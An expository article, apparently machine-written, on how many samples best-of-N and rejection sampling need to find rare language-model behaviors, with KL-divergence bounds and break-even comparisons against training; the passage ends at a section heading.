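# The cost of selecting rare behaviors from a language model by repeated sampling

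## Choosing outputs from a language model with a verifier

A language model continues a prompt by picking each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a different response on every run. This makes it possible to steer the model without further training by drawing many responses to one prompt, scoring each with a second program, and keeping the one with the highest score. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that chat services often rely on related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, which use extra computation on a single query. The method takes little computation when the model often produces the wanted response, but when that response is rare, most draws are wasted. The number wasted depends on the probability that the model produces that response.

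### Behaviors and their probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It then samples one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write this, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $H$ tokens, as

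$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid y_1, \dots, y_{h-1}, x).$$

A three-token response with step probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Useful responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so almost any exact response has a tiny probability, even if the model is very good at the task.

Fortunately, users rarely need one exact string. Any number of different programs compute the same function, which is one reason why Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, judged generated programs by running them and not by comparing their text with a reference solution. The thing to ask for is a set of responses: all programs that do the job, all correct proofs of a theorem, all replies in a given style. Call this set $B$ the target behavior. Its base probability $p$ is the chance that a single response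 falls inside it:

$$p = \sum_{y \in B} \pi(y \mid x).$$

The "base" in the name refers to the base model, which is the model that supplies the samples, before anyone changes it to obtain the target behavior. It may already have had extensive training, including training to follow instructions.

The base probability varies widely between prompts. Chen and colleagues report the chance that one sample from Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on public code, passes the tests for each of three small programming problems. The probability is 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a string in groups of three characters. Each solution takes at most a few lines, but Codex is 180 times as likely to solve the first problem in one sample as the third.

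### Verifiers, best-of-N and rejection sampling

A verifier is a program or model that scores a finished response or labels it a hit or a miss, where a hit is a response that shows the target behavior. Unit tests are a verifier for code, and a proof checker is one for formal mathematics. Where no such program exists, a trained model can serve as the verifier.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a verifier for grade-school arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, labeled each by whether it reached the right final number, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored as most likely to be correct. This improved on taking a single answer from a fine-tuned model by about as much as making the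 model 30 times larger. The labels were imperfect because a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning still counted as correct.

Their procedure is an instance of best-of-N, which draws N responses independently from the base model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling is similar but sets no number in advance and draws until the verifier accepts a response. It returns only accepted responses but may run for a very long time, whereas best-of-N takes a known number of draws and always returns a response, though possibly a failed one. Lambert traces the name "rejection sampling" to computational statistics, where one samples from an easy distribution and filters the results to imitate a difficult one. Work on language models also uses the name for a training method, in which developers filter responses and then fine-tune the model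 on those that pass. The statistical sense, which involves no training, is the relevant one for selection.

The second of the three programming problems asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions, counting positions from zero. The problem statement includes three examples, with correct outputs 12, 9 and 0, which can serve as unit tests. Suppose five draws from the model give the following invented programs.

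| Draw | What the program sums | [5, 8, 7, 1] | [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | [30, 13, 24, 321] | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all odd numbers | 13 | 15 | 334 | 0 |
| 2 | all numbers at even positions | 12 | 9 | 54 | 2 |
| 3 | odd numbers at even positions | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | odd numbers at odd positions | 1 | 6 | 334 | 0 |
| 5 | even numbers at even positions | 0 | 0 | 54 | 0 |

Best-of-5, with the number of passed tests as the score, returns the third program. Rejection sampling with the rule "accept only if all three tests pass" returns the same program and stops after three draws. The user sees the correct program and none of the four wrong ones. This result is partly luck, because with a base probability of 0.17, five draws contain at least one hit only $1 - 0.83^5$, or about 61%, of the time. Without the third test, the second program would have tied with the correct one,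 and the verifier would have counted a wrong program as a hit.

### Measuring success over many draws

Researchers who evaluate models by repeated sampling usually report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is a hit. For a single problem with a known base probability this is $1-(1-p)^k$, but in practice nobody knows $p$ exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number of samples, $n$, count the $c$ samples that pass, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ includes at least one that passes:

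$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Averaging this over all problems gives pass@k. In the table above, $n$ is 5 and $c$ is 1. Of the ten possible pairs of draws, four contain the correct program, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.4. Plugging the observed hit rate of one in five into the simpler formula would give 0.36, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is equivalent to best-of-k with an oracle, a selector that already knows the test results. It is therefore an upper bound on what an imperfect verifier can achieve with the same samples. On their 164 programming problems, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the real unit tests to select a sample, but only 44.5% when they selected the one to which the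 model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token. Most of the gain over a single sample therefore depended on being able to recognize a correct program.

### A new objective for an unchanged model

Selecting outputs with a verifier leaves the base model unchanged. Suppose the user in the example now wants short code and replaces the unit tests with a program that ranks shorter answers higher. The second answer, which fits into the expression `sum(lst[::2])`, could well be selected from the same five samples. Whoever controls the verifier controls what the combined system optimizes and can change it between queries.

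Best-of-N also works for people who have no access to the model's weights, because it needs only the model's responses. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another company's in-car assistant to feedback from its own customers. The manufacturer can request responses over an interface but cannot alter the model or see the probabilities it assigns.

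Selection does change the distribution of what comes out at the end. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N returns a response $y$ with probability

$$\bigl(F(y) + \pi(y \mid x)\bigr)^N - F(y)^N,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that one draw from the base model scores lower than $y$. The first term is the chance that all N draws score no higher than $y$, and the second removes the cases in which $y$ itself never appears. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derive this distribution in an equivalent form. With N equal to 1 it is simply the base model. As N grows, probability moves toward the responses at the top of the verifier's ranking, and only the ranking matters, not the size of the scores. A response with zero probability under the base model keeps a probability of zero, however large N becomes. Selection can make a rare response common,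 but it cannot supply one that the model never writes.

The usual measure of how far a distribution has moved is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951). For a new distribution $Q$ and a base distribution $P$ it is

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y) \ln \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)},$$

the average, over responses drawn from $Q$, of the logarithm of how much more likely $Q$ makes them than $P$ does. Imagine a base model that answers formally 10% of the time and informally 90% of the time, and a selection procedure that makes the two equally common. Treating the style as the only thing that varies, the divergence is

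$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.80 - 0.29 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the example gives 0.37. If selection returned only formal answers, the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. More generally, if selection keeps only the hits, in the proportions in which the base model produces them, the output's divergence from the base model is ln(1/p) nats. For the string-unscrambling problem, where the base probability is 0.005, this is 5.3 nats.

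KL distance compares output distributions rather than weights. As Lambert remarks, it can be measured for best-of-N sampling even though the underlying model has not changed. It can also be measured for a retrained model, so selection and training can be compared on the same scale.

### Search at each use, or training once

The same verifier can instead be used to train the objective into the model's weights. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes both uses for a verifier that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In inference-time selection, the verifier picks among the responses to a question. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm samples k responses to each prompt, scores them with the verifier, updates the weights based on the scores, and repeats with the updated model. The result is a trained policy, a model that produces the target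 behavior directly, with one draw per query and no verifier.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post by the AI safety researcher Beren Millidge, gives general terms for this contrast. Direct optimization computes a good response to each new situation separately. The standard example is a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves before each turn. Amortized optimization learns a function from a collection of situations and successful solutions, then answers each new situation with a single evaluation of that function. Collecting the solutions and fitting the function takes a lot of work, but that work happens once and is spread over all later uses. A comment under the post classifies rejection sampling against a reward model as direct and reinforcement learning against the same reward model as amortized.

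Amortizing the search by training a policy saves computation only if the policy answers enough queries. Suppose best-of-100 gives satisfactory answers, so every query takes 100 draws. If training a policy to equal quality takes as much computation as a million draws, and the trained policy needs one draw per query, each query saves 99 draws and the savings match the computation used in training after about 10,000 queries. Training would therefore make sense for a company with millions of customers but not for a user with fifty queries. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a small model that wrote movie reviews so that a single draw would imitate the output of best-of-N with a score for positive sentiment. Their model came closer to best-of-N than the other fine-tuning methods they tried, but best-of-N itself still gave the best combination of high scores and low KL divergence.

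The trained policy cannot freely switch objectives, because a policy that is good for one reward may be bad for another. Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) treats this loss of flexibility as a tradeoff for efficiency.

The two kinds of optimization can also be combined. Millidge notes that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, uses learned networks to propose and evaluate moves and then searches among them. Best-of-N on a language model has a similar structure. The base model is the product of extensive amortized optimization, and its training determines which responses appear often enough to select. The search adds comparatively little, since it only selects from the responses the base model generates.

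For common behaviors, choosing between search and training is thus mostly a matter of comparing how much compute each uses. The choice is harder for rare behaviors, because selection needs on the order of 1/p draws per hit, where p is the probability of the behavior in one draw, and training needs successful examples too. Millidge calls obtaining these solutions the key challenge of amortized optimization, and the reinforcement-learning loop obtains them by sampling from the model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) treats the starting probability as an experimental variable, using a preliminary round of fine-tuning to raise or lower the chance of a target response before reinforcement learning begins. If a verifier accepts only responses that the base model almost never produces, how much sampling does selection need to find them, and does training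 avoid that sampling or do it in advance?

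## How many samples a rare behavior requires

The number of samples needed to select a rare behavior can be calculated with elementary probability, and all sides of the debate over rare behaviors accept the result. The calculation assumes that each draw from the base model has the same probability $p$ of being a hit, that the draws are independent, and that the verifier detects every hit.

### Waiting for a hit

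If each draw is a hit with probability $p$, the chance of at least one hit in $N$ draws is $1-(1-p)^N$, as in the formula for pass@k on a single problem. Rejection sampling continues until the first hit, which takes $T$ draws on average. The first draw always happens, and with probability $1-p$ it misses and the process starts again, so $T = 1 + (1-p)T$, which gives $T = 1/p$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same result for a language model that generates responses until one reaches a threshold score.

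If a behavior appears with small probability $p$ per draw, the chance of not seeing it in $1/p$ draws is about $1/e$, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about $3/p$ draws, because $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ gives $N = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, with $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. Reducing it to 1% takes about $4.6/p$ draws.

| Base probability $p$ | Average draws to the first hit | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit in 1,000 draws |
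|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | 10 | 29 | almost 100% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 100 | 299 | 99.996% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 2,995 | 63% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 30,000 | 9.5% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 million | 3 million | 0.1% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 10 million | 30 million | 0.01% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 100 million | 300 million | 0.001% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1 billion | 3 billion | 0.0001% |

The expected number of remaining draws stays the same however many have already failed. If $p$ is one in a million and the first million draws have all failed, the expected wait is still another million draws.

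The base probability also depends on the prompt, so the expected number of draws should be calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Codex solved the three small programming problems described earlier with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Averaging these probabilities first gives 0.36, which would suggest about three draws per problem, but the actual average is 69 because the string-unscrambling problem takes 200 draws on average. A few hard prompts can account for nearly all the sampling a system does.

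### When no hit appears

In practice $p$ is usually unknown. Someone who has drawn N responses without a hit may want to conclude that the model cannot produce the behavior, but the data support only an upper limit on $p$. The largest $p$ that would still give N misses in a row at least 5% of the time is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/N},$$

and this is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event of interest. For N above 30 or so, $3/N$ is a good approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 draws the exact limit is 0.00299 and the approximation is 0.003.

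*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions medical reviewers that observing no adverse events does not show that a treatment is free of them, and the same reasoning applies to sampling from a language model. If a developer draws 10,000 responses to a prompt and finds no hits, the result is still compatible with a base probability $p$ of 0.0003. At that rate, a service that answered the same prompt a million times would produce about 300 hits. The probability could be even higher if the verifier misses some hits. To conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $10^{-9}$, the developer would need three billion draws with no hits.

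Measuring $p$ takes more draws than finding one hit. The share of hits among N draws has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so an estimate good to within 10% needs around $100/p$ draws. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in estimating the risk of climate extremes and structural failures, where most samples miss the event and add little information. In the paper's test problem, a randomly disturbed system crosses a threshold with probability 0.0012. Reducing the noise strength to a tenth lowers the probability to $3.7 \times 10^{-22}$, far too small to estimate from the 100,000 direct simulations in the paper's comparison.

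### A limit on every selection rule

It is natural to hope that a cleverer way of choosing among the N responses would reduce the number of draws. It cannot. Let $y_1, \dots, y_N$ be independent draws from the base model, and let a rule return one of them, $y_J$. The choice $J$ may depend on all the responses, on any scores, on further random numbers, and on perfect knowledge of which responses are hits. The returned response lies in the target set $B$ only if at least one of the draws does, so

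$$\Pr(y_J \in B) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{some } y_i \in B) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(y_i \in B) \;=\; Np.$$

If a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, no rule for selecting among 1,000 samples will return it more than one time in a thousand. Improving the verifier helps only until it always selects the behavior when at least one sample shows it.

Deciding when to stop based on the draws so far does not help either. Under any such rule, the expected number of hits is $p$ times the expected number of draws (Wald's identity). The chance of returning a hit cannot exceed the expected number of hits. A rule that always ends with a hit must therefore use at least $1/p$ draws on average, and rejection sampling achieves this minimum.

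The proof works for any set of responses, including a set of one, so no selection rule makes any individual response more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) contains the same limit in another form. It bounds the Rényi divergence of best-of-N from the base model. Rényi divergence is a family of divergences with an adjustable order. As the order goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio of a response's probability under best-of-N to its probability under the base model, and the bound becomes $\ln N$.

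The limit also applies to harm. If one draw is harmful with probability $h$, selection among $N$ draws returns a harmful response with probability at most $Nh$. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a design for safer agents, relies on this kind of guarantee. It picks at random from the best-rated fraction of a base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's result that picking from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

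Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study a harder version of the problem, in which the returned draw must follow a given target distribution. The classical solution accepts each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of its target probability to its base probability. If the largest such ratio is $M$, the chance that all $n$ draws are rejected is at most $e^{-n/M}$. When the target is the base model restricted to hits, every hit has the ratio $1/p$, so $M = 1/p$. Setting $e^{-np}$ to 0.05 again gives about $3/p$ draws. Block and Polyanskiy also prove lower bounds, so this order of draws is necessary as well as sufficient.

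The proof assumes that the system draws complete responses independently and returns one exactly as the base model wrote it. It does not cover systems that repair failed attempts, show the model its earlier mistakes, or check partial responses and abandon the bad ones early.

### Where the exponential comes from

The number of samples required, $1/p$, doubles when the behavior becomes half as likely. People often describe this number as exponential. It is not exponential in $p$, but $p$ is often a product of many factors, and $1/p$ can then grow exponentially with the number of factors.

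Suppose a proof requires ten particular steps, and the model takes each one with probability 0.1, given that it got the previous ones right. Then $p = 0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$, and a hit takes ten billion draws on average. An eleventh step of the same kind would raise this to a hundred billion. In general, $L$ required steps of probability $q$ each cost

$$\frac{1}{p} = q^{-L} = e^{L \ln(1/q)}$$

draws, which is exponential in $L$.

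The number of draws required depends heavily on the reliability of each step. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and hardly needs selection, while a chain of 1,000 steps takes about 23,000 draws on average. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, 100 steps take about 38,000 draws on average, and 1,000 steps take more than $10^{45}$.

A required step in this calculation is a point where the model might go wrong, so there can be far fewer steps than tokens. Many tokens are almost certain given the preceding ones, such as the second half of a word or the closing bracket of an expression, and they barely change the product. When several continuations are acceptable, their probabilities add up. A long response takes many samples to find only if the model repeatedly has a substantial chance of failing as it writes.

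A behavior can also become rarer as a text gets longer, even when no single step is essential. Suppose a base model writes short sentences half the time, independently from one sentence to the next, and a user wants a text in which at least 90% of sentences are short. For ten sentences, the base probability is 11 in 1,024, so the user needs about 93 draws on average. For a hundred sentences, the same requirement has a base probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$, so the user needs about 65 million billion draws on average.

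### KL divergence and the sample size

KL divergence gives a way to express this cost without counting steps. Let $\pi_B$ be the base model restricted to hits, which gives each hit the probability $\pi(y \mid x)/p$ and every other response zero. Its distance of $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the base model follows directly from the definition:

$$D(\pi_B \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{y \in B} \pi_B(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)/p}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \ln\frac{1}{p} = -\ln p.$$

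The result is exact because the ratio inside the logarithm is the same for every hit. The divergence grows by 2.3 nats each time the behavior becomes ten times rarer, so it runs from 2.3 nats at the top of the table above to 20.7 at the bottom. The average number of draws, $1/p$, is the exponential of the divergence.

No distribution that always shows the behavior can lie closer to the base model. For any distribution $Q$ that produces only hits,

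$$D(Q \,\|\, \pi) = D(Q \,\|\, \pi_B) + \ln\frac{1}{p},$$

and the first term on the right is never negative. This holds for a retrained model as much as for a selection procedure, though the distance alone does not determine how much computation training needs to cover it.

A run of rejection sampling also gives an estimate of the distance. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the first hit comes on draw $M$, the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M-1}$ equals $\ln(1/p)$ on average. For example, a run that ends on draw 200 gives an estimate of about 5.9 nats.

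The link between divergence and sample size is less straightforward for targets other than "the base model, but only hits". *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) examines this link for a related task. Importance sampling estimates an average under a target distribution using draws from a base distribution, and corrects for the mismatch by weighting each draw by the ratio $\rho$ of its target probability to its base probability. Unlike selection, it uses all the draws and returns a number. The paper shows that when the KL divergence of the target from the base is $L$, about $e^L$ draws are necessary and sufficient, provided that $\ln \rho$ stays close to its average $L$ for typical draws from the target.

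The theorem has two halves. With $e^{L+t}$ draws, the expected error in the estimated average of a function $f$ is at most

$$\|f\| \left( e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr(\ln \rho > L + t/2)} \right),$$

where $\|f\|$ measures the typical size of $f$ and the probability refers to draws from the target. For the other half, Chatterjee and Diaconis take the constant function 1, whose average is 1 under any distribution. With only $e^{L-t}$ draws, the chance that the estimate reaches $1-\delta$ is at most

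$$e^{-t/2} + \frac{\Pr(\ln \rho \le L - t/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

The estimate fails when $\ln N$ is below $L$ and works when it is above, with a transition about as wide as the usual fluctuations of $\ln \rho$. For the restricted base model, $\ln \rho$ does not fluctuate. The estimate of the constant 1 is then the number of hits divided by $Np$, which is zero until the first hit.

Chatterjee and Diaconis work through a coin-flip example that fits the short-sentence case. If the base makes each of 100 sentences short with probability 0.5 and the target does so with probability 0.9, the divergence is 36.8 nats, and $e^{36.8}$ is about $10^{16}$. Getting a text with at least 90 short sentences takes about seven times as many draws. The logarithm of the ratio fluctuates by about 6.6 nats, so the theorem determines the sample size only to within a factor of several hundred. The divergence grows in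 proportion to the length of the text, while the fluctuations grow only with the square root of the length.

Another of their examples shows that long sequences do not necessarily require many samples. It uses paths from one corner of an $n$ by $n$ grid to the opposite corner that move only up or right. The base distribution chooses each move by a coin flip until the path reaches the edge and the remaining moves are forced. The target makes all paths equally likely. The divergence $L$ between the two grows only logarithmically with $n$, and $e^L$ is about $\sqrt{\pi n}/4$. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is about 14, although each path has 2,000 steps and there are about $10^{600}$ paths.

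The condition on $\ln \rho$ is easy to violate with rare behaviors. Suppose the base probability is $10^{-9}$ and the target is a model that shows the behavior 10% of the time and otherwise responds as before. The divergence is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-9}} + 0.9 \ln 0.9 \approx 1.84 - 0.09 = 1.75 \text{ nats},$$

and $e^{1.75}$ is less than six. But six draws come nowhere near the target, because by the $Np$ bound no selection rule can return the behavior 10% of the time with fewer than a hundred million draws. KL divergence is an average over the target's responses, and here 90% of those are ordinary responses that cost nothing to obtain. Block and Polyanskiy allow for such cases in their general result. If the returned response may differ from the target by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any event, around $e^{L/\varepsilon}$ draws always suffice, and for some targets nothing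 substantially smaller does.

Many theorists about language models therefore use a coverage coefficient in place of KL divergence. Huang and colleagues define it as the average of the ratio $\rho$ itself over responses from the target. For the restricted base model, this equals $1/p$. For the model that shows the behavior 10% of the time, it is about ten million, a much better warning than the figure of six from KL divergence. Coverage can also overstate how many samples are needed, because large ratios dominate the average. In the example with 100 sentences, it is about $3 \times 10^{21}$, roughly 300,000 times the figure from KL divergence. The two measures agree in some settings. Li and colleagues analyzed their methods using both variance and KL divergence, and found that the required sample sizes grew at the same rate and differed only in constants.

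### The divergence of best-of-N

Best-of-N fixes the number of draws, so the question becomes how far N draws can move the output from the base model. The standard formula for the divergence is

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that each has a negligible probability. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's responses that score lower than a given draw. For a single draw, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, it has density $N u^{N-1}$, which is also the ratio of the best-of-N distribution to the base distribution. The divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm, $\ln N + (N-1)\ln u$, over best-of-N draws. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/N$ for these draws, the divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$.

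Keeping the best of 1,000 draws gives a distribution with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the original model, and keeping the best of a million gives 12.8. In a 2022 post on the mathematics of optimizing an imperfect objective, OpenAI called this logarithmic growth the main limitation of best-of-N. In experiments on tasks such as text summarization, reinforcement learning had reached about 10 nats before further optimization made the results worse. OpenAI calculated that best-of-N would need around 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence.

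Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though several papers have used it as an exact equality. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better output with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$, so the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, for any N. The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws. The derivation of the equality fails because the same response can be drawn more than once, and a duplicate doesn't change which response is best.

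If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so it is accurate when $N^2\delta$ is small, which is often the case for long texts and modest N. When the best response is common enough to appear many times among the N draws, the error grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and found it noticeably too high at about 20 draws for prompts whose answers vary little, such as a question about the capital of France.

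They also constructed a case in which the model has five possible outputs. The best has probability $10^{-4}$, and the other four are equally likely. As N grows, the divergence soon levels off because best-of-N almost always returns the second-best output. It climbs again only when N approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to appear.

A verifier that only labels responses as hits or misses also creates ties. If best-of-N breaks them at random, its output distribution approaches the base model restricted to hits as N grows, and the divergence cannot exceed $\ln(1/p)$. For the string-unscrambling problem, this limit is 5.3 nats, but the formula gives 10.5 for 100,000 draws, almost twice the true value.

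Comparisons of overall quality can make best-of-N look more powerful than it is for rare behaviors. Evaluators often report a win rate, the chance that the selected response scores higher than one fresh draw, with ties counting half. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate of best-of-N is at most $N/(N+1)$, and is close to that bound when individual responses are improbable. They conclude that fewer than 1,000 draws achieve very good combinations of win rate and divergence. With 1,000 draws the win rate can be as high as 99.9%, but a behavior with a base probability $p$ of one in a million appears at most 0.1% of the time. Finding that behavior takes about $1/p$ draws, or one million.

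### Best-of-N and KL-constrained reinforcement learning

Developers who train a model against a reward often limit how far it may move from the base model, to preserve its other abilities. In KL-constrained reinforcement learning, the goal is to find the distribution with the highest expected reward among those whose KL divergence from the base model is at most some budget $\Delta$. The solution multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{\alpha r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the response's reward and $\alpha$ is as large as the budget allows, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

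Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-N comes close to this solution when $N = e^{\Delta}$. They make two strong assumptions: the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each token. As responses get longer and the budget grows in proportion to their length, the divergence between the two methods' outputs, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than the length.

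Real language models satisfy neither assumption, but Yang and colleagues ran small numerical tests without them. For random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-N stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimal solution for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the gap was larger but stayed below 0.5 nats. The result helps explain why plain best-of-N matched or beat more elaborate training methods in several earlier experiments.

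When the verifier labels responses only as hits or misses, the optimal solution and best-of-N with random tie-breaking produce the same family of output distributions for any model. Both raise the probability of every hit by one common factor and lower the probability of every miss by another. If both have the same divergence from the base model, they are the same distribution.

The rule $N = e^{\Delta}$ does not hold for rare behaviors that a verifier can only accept or reject, so a small KL budget does not mean that a few draws are enough. With a budget of 1.75 nats, a trained policy can show a one-in-a-billion behavior 10% of the time, but best-of-N needs about a hundred million draws to match that policy's output. This does not happen when the reward is summed over many tokens, because the change is then spread evenly along the response and no single rare event accounts for most of it.

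The equivalence also does not show that training reaches the optimal solution, or how much computation that would take. OpenAI observed that "not all nats are equal" because best-of-N gained more reward per nat than reinforcement learning at small divergences but needed more computation at large ones. Under the rule $N = e^{\Delta}$, a budget of 20 nats corresponds to nearly 500 million draws, which best-of-N would have to repeat for every query. Reinforcement learning changes the model between draws, so later samples no longer come from the distribution to which the $Np$ bound applies.

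## The view that rare behaviors have to be trained in

Best-of-N leaves the base model unchanged, so a user who needs ten thousand draws to get one hit can expect to need another ten thousand for the next query. People who hold this view conclude that anyone who wants a rare behavior regularly should train the model to produce it. Selection takes about 1/p draws on every use, while training is done once and leaves a model that needs only a draw or two. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge expects advanced AI systems to rely mainly on amortized optimization because its computational advantages are so large. Millidge compares them to people, who handle familiar tasks by habit and plan deliberately only when a task is new and matters to them.

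### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs as much as T generations and yields a trained policy that hits with probability h. Rejection sampling from the base model takes 1/p draws per hit on average, and rejection sampling from the trained policy takes 1/h. After n uses the totals are n/p for the base model and T + n/h for the trained policy, and these are equal when

$$n = \frac{T}{1/p - 1/h}.$$

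Suppose training a policy to produce a behavior half the time takes as much compute as a million generations. If the base model produces the behavior with probability $10^{-4}$, each use takes 2 draws on average instead of 10,000, and training saves compute overall after about 100 uses. If the base probability is 0.1, each use saves only 8 draws, and training breaks even after 125,000 uses. A user with a few thousand queries would then use less compute by sampling from the base model.

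| Base probability $p$ | Draws per use, base model | Draws saved per use | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | 10 | 8 | 125,000 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 100 | 98 | about 10,200 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 9,998 | about 100 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 million | 999,998 | just over 1 |

For rare behaviors, how reliably the trained policy produces the behavior hardly affects the break-even point. If it succeeded only 5% of the time, the break-even point in the $10^{-4}$ case would still be about 100 uses. The training cost matters much more, because the break-even point is proportional to it.

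The table sets T at a million generations in every row, which favors training. If training needs 1,000 hits as examples and the only way to get them is to sample the base model, T is at least 1,000/p, and the break-even point is at least about 1,000 uses, however rare the behavior is. Someone who needs a one-in-a-billion behavior only once would then gain nothing from training. The table's figures apply if the examples come from elsewhere, such as human experts.

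### A break-even count from measured running times

The formula counts only generations, but a verifier can take far more compute to run than the model. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) calculated break-even points that include this compute for discrete diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over multiple steps. Their baseline, sequential Monte Carlo, develops several partial sequences in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the others. At every step, the model guesses one or more completions of each partial sequence, and the reward model scores them to estimate how promising the sequence is. Kim and colleagues trained a small add-on network to predict this estimate directly, so the reward model runs only once, at the end.

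Their break-even point is the time spent on training divided by the time saved per sample.

| Task | Time for one scoring, relative to one pass of the model | Seconds per sample, before and after training | Hours of training | Samples to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | 40 | 109 and 2.0 | 6.0 | 202 |
| DNA design | 1.2 | 2.8 and 0.5 | 1.1 | 1,716 |
| Toxic text | 0.3 | 1.9 and 1.4 | 6.7 | 56,727 |
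| Chat responses | 0.8 | 6.8 and 3.9 | 55 | 67,940 |

How much time training saves depends mainly on how long each scoring takes. To score a protein, the reward model has to predict how its amino acid sequence folds, which takes 1.36 seconds, and the untrained search does this about 80 times per sample. A toxicity classifier runs in a few milliseconds, so training saves little time there. Kim and colleagues conclude that running the search directly can be preferable when scoring is fast and the user needs few samples.

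In the protein task, the 192 training examples came from the compute-heavy search. Producing each example took about as much compute as training later saves per sample, so training breaks even after slightly more than 192 samples. The same calculation above gave a break-even point of 1,000 uses for 1,000 examples.

The model that generates the sequences stays the same, and training replaces only the repeated scoring, so these figures do not compare a trained policy with best-of-N. They also do not carry over to very rare behaviors. Kim and colleagues note that when high-reward outputs are sparse, the search finds poor examples and their method can struggle.

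### Copying best-of-N into the weights

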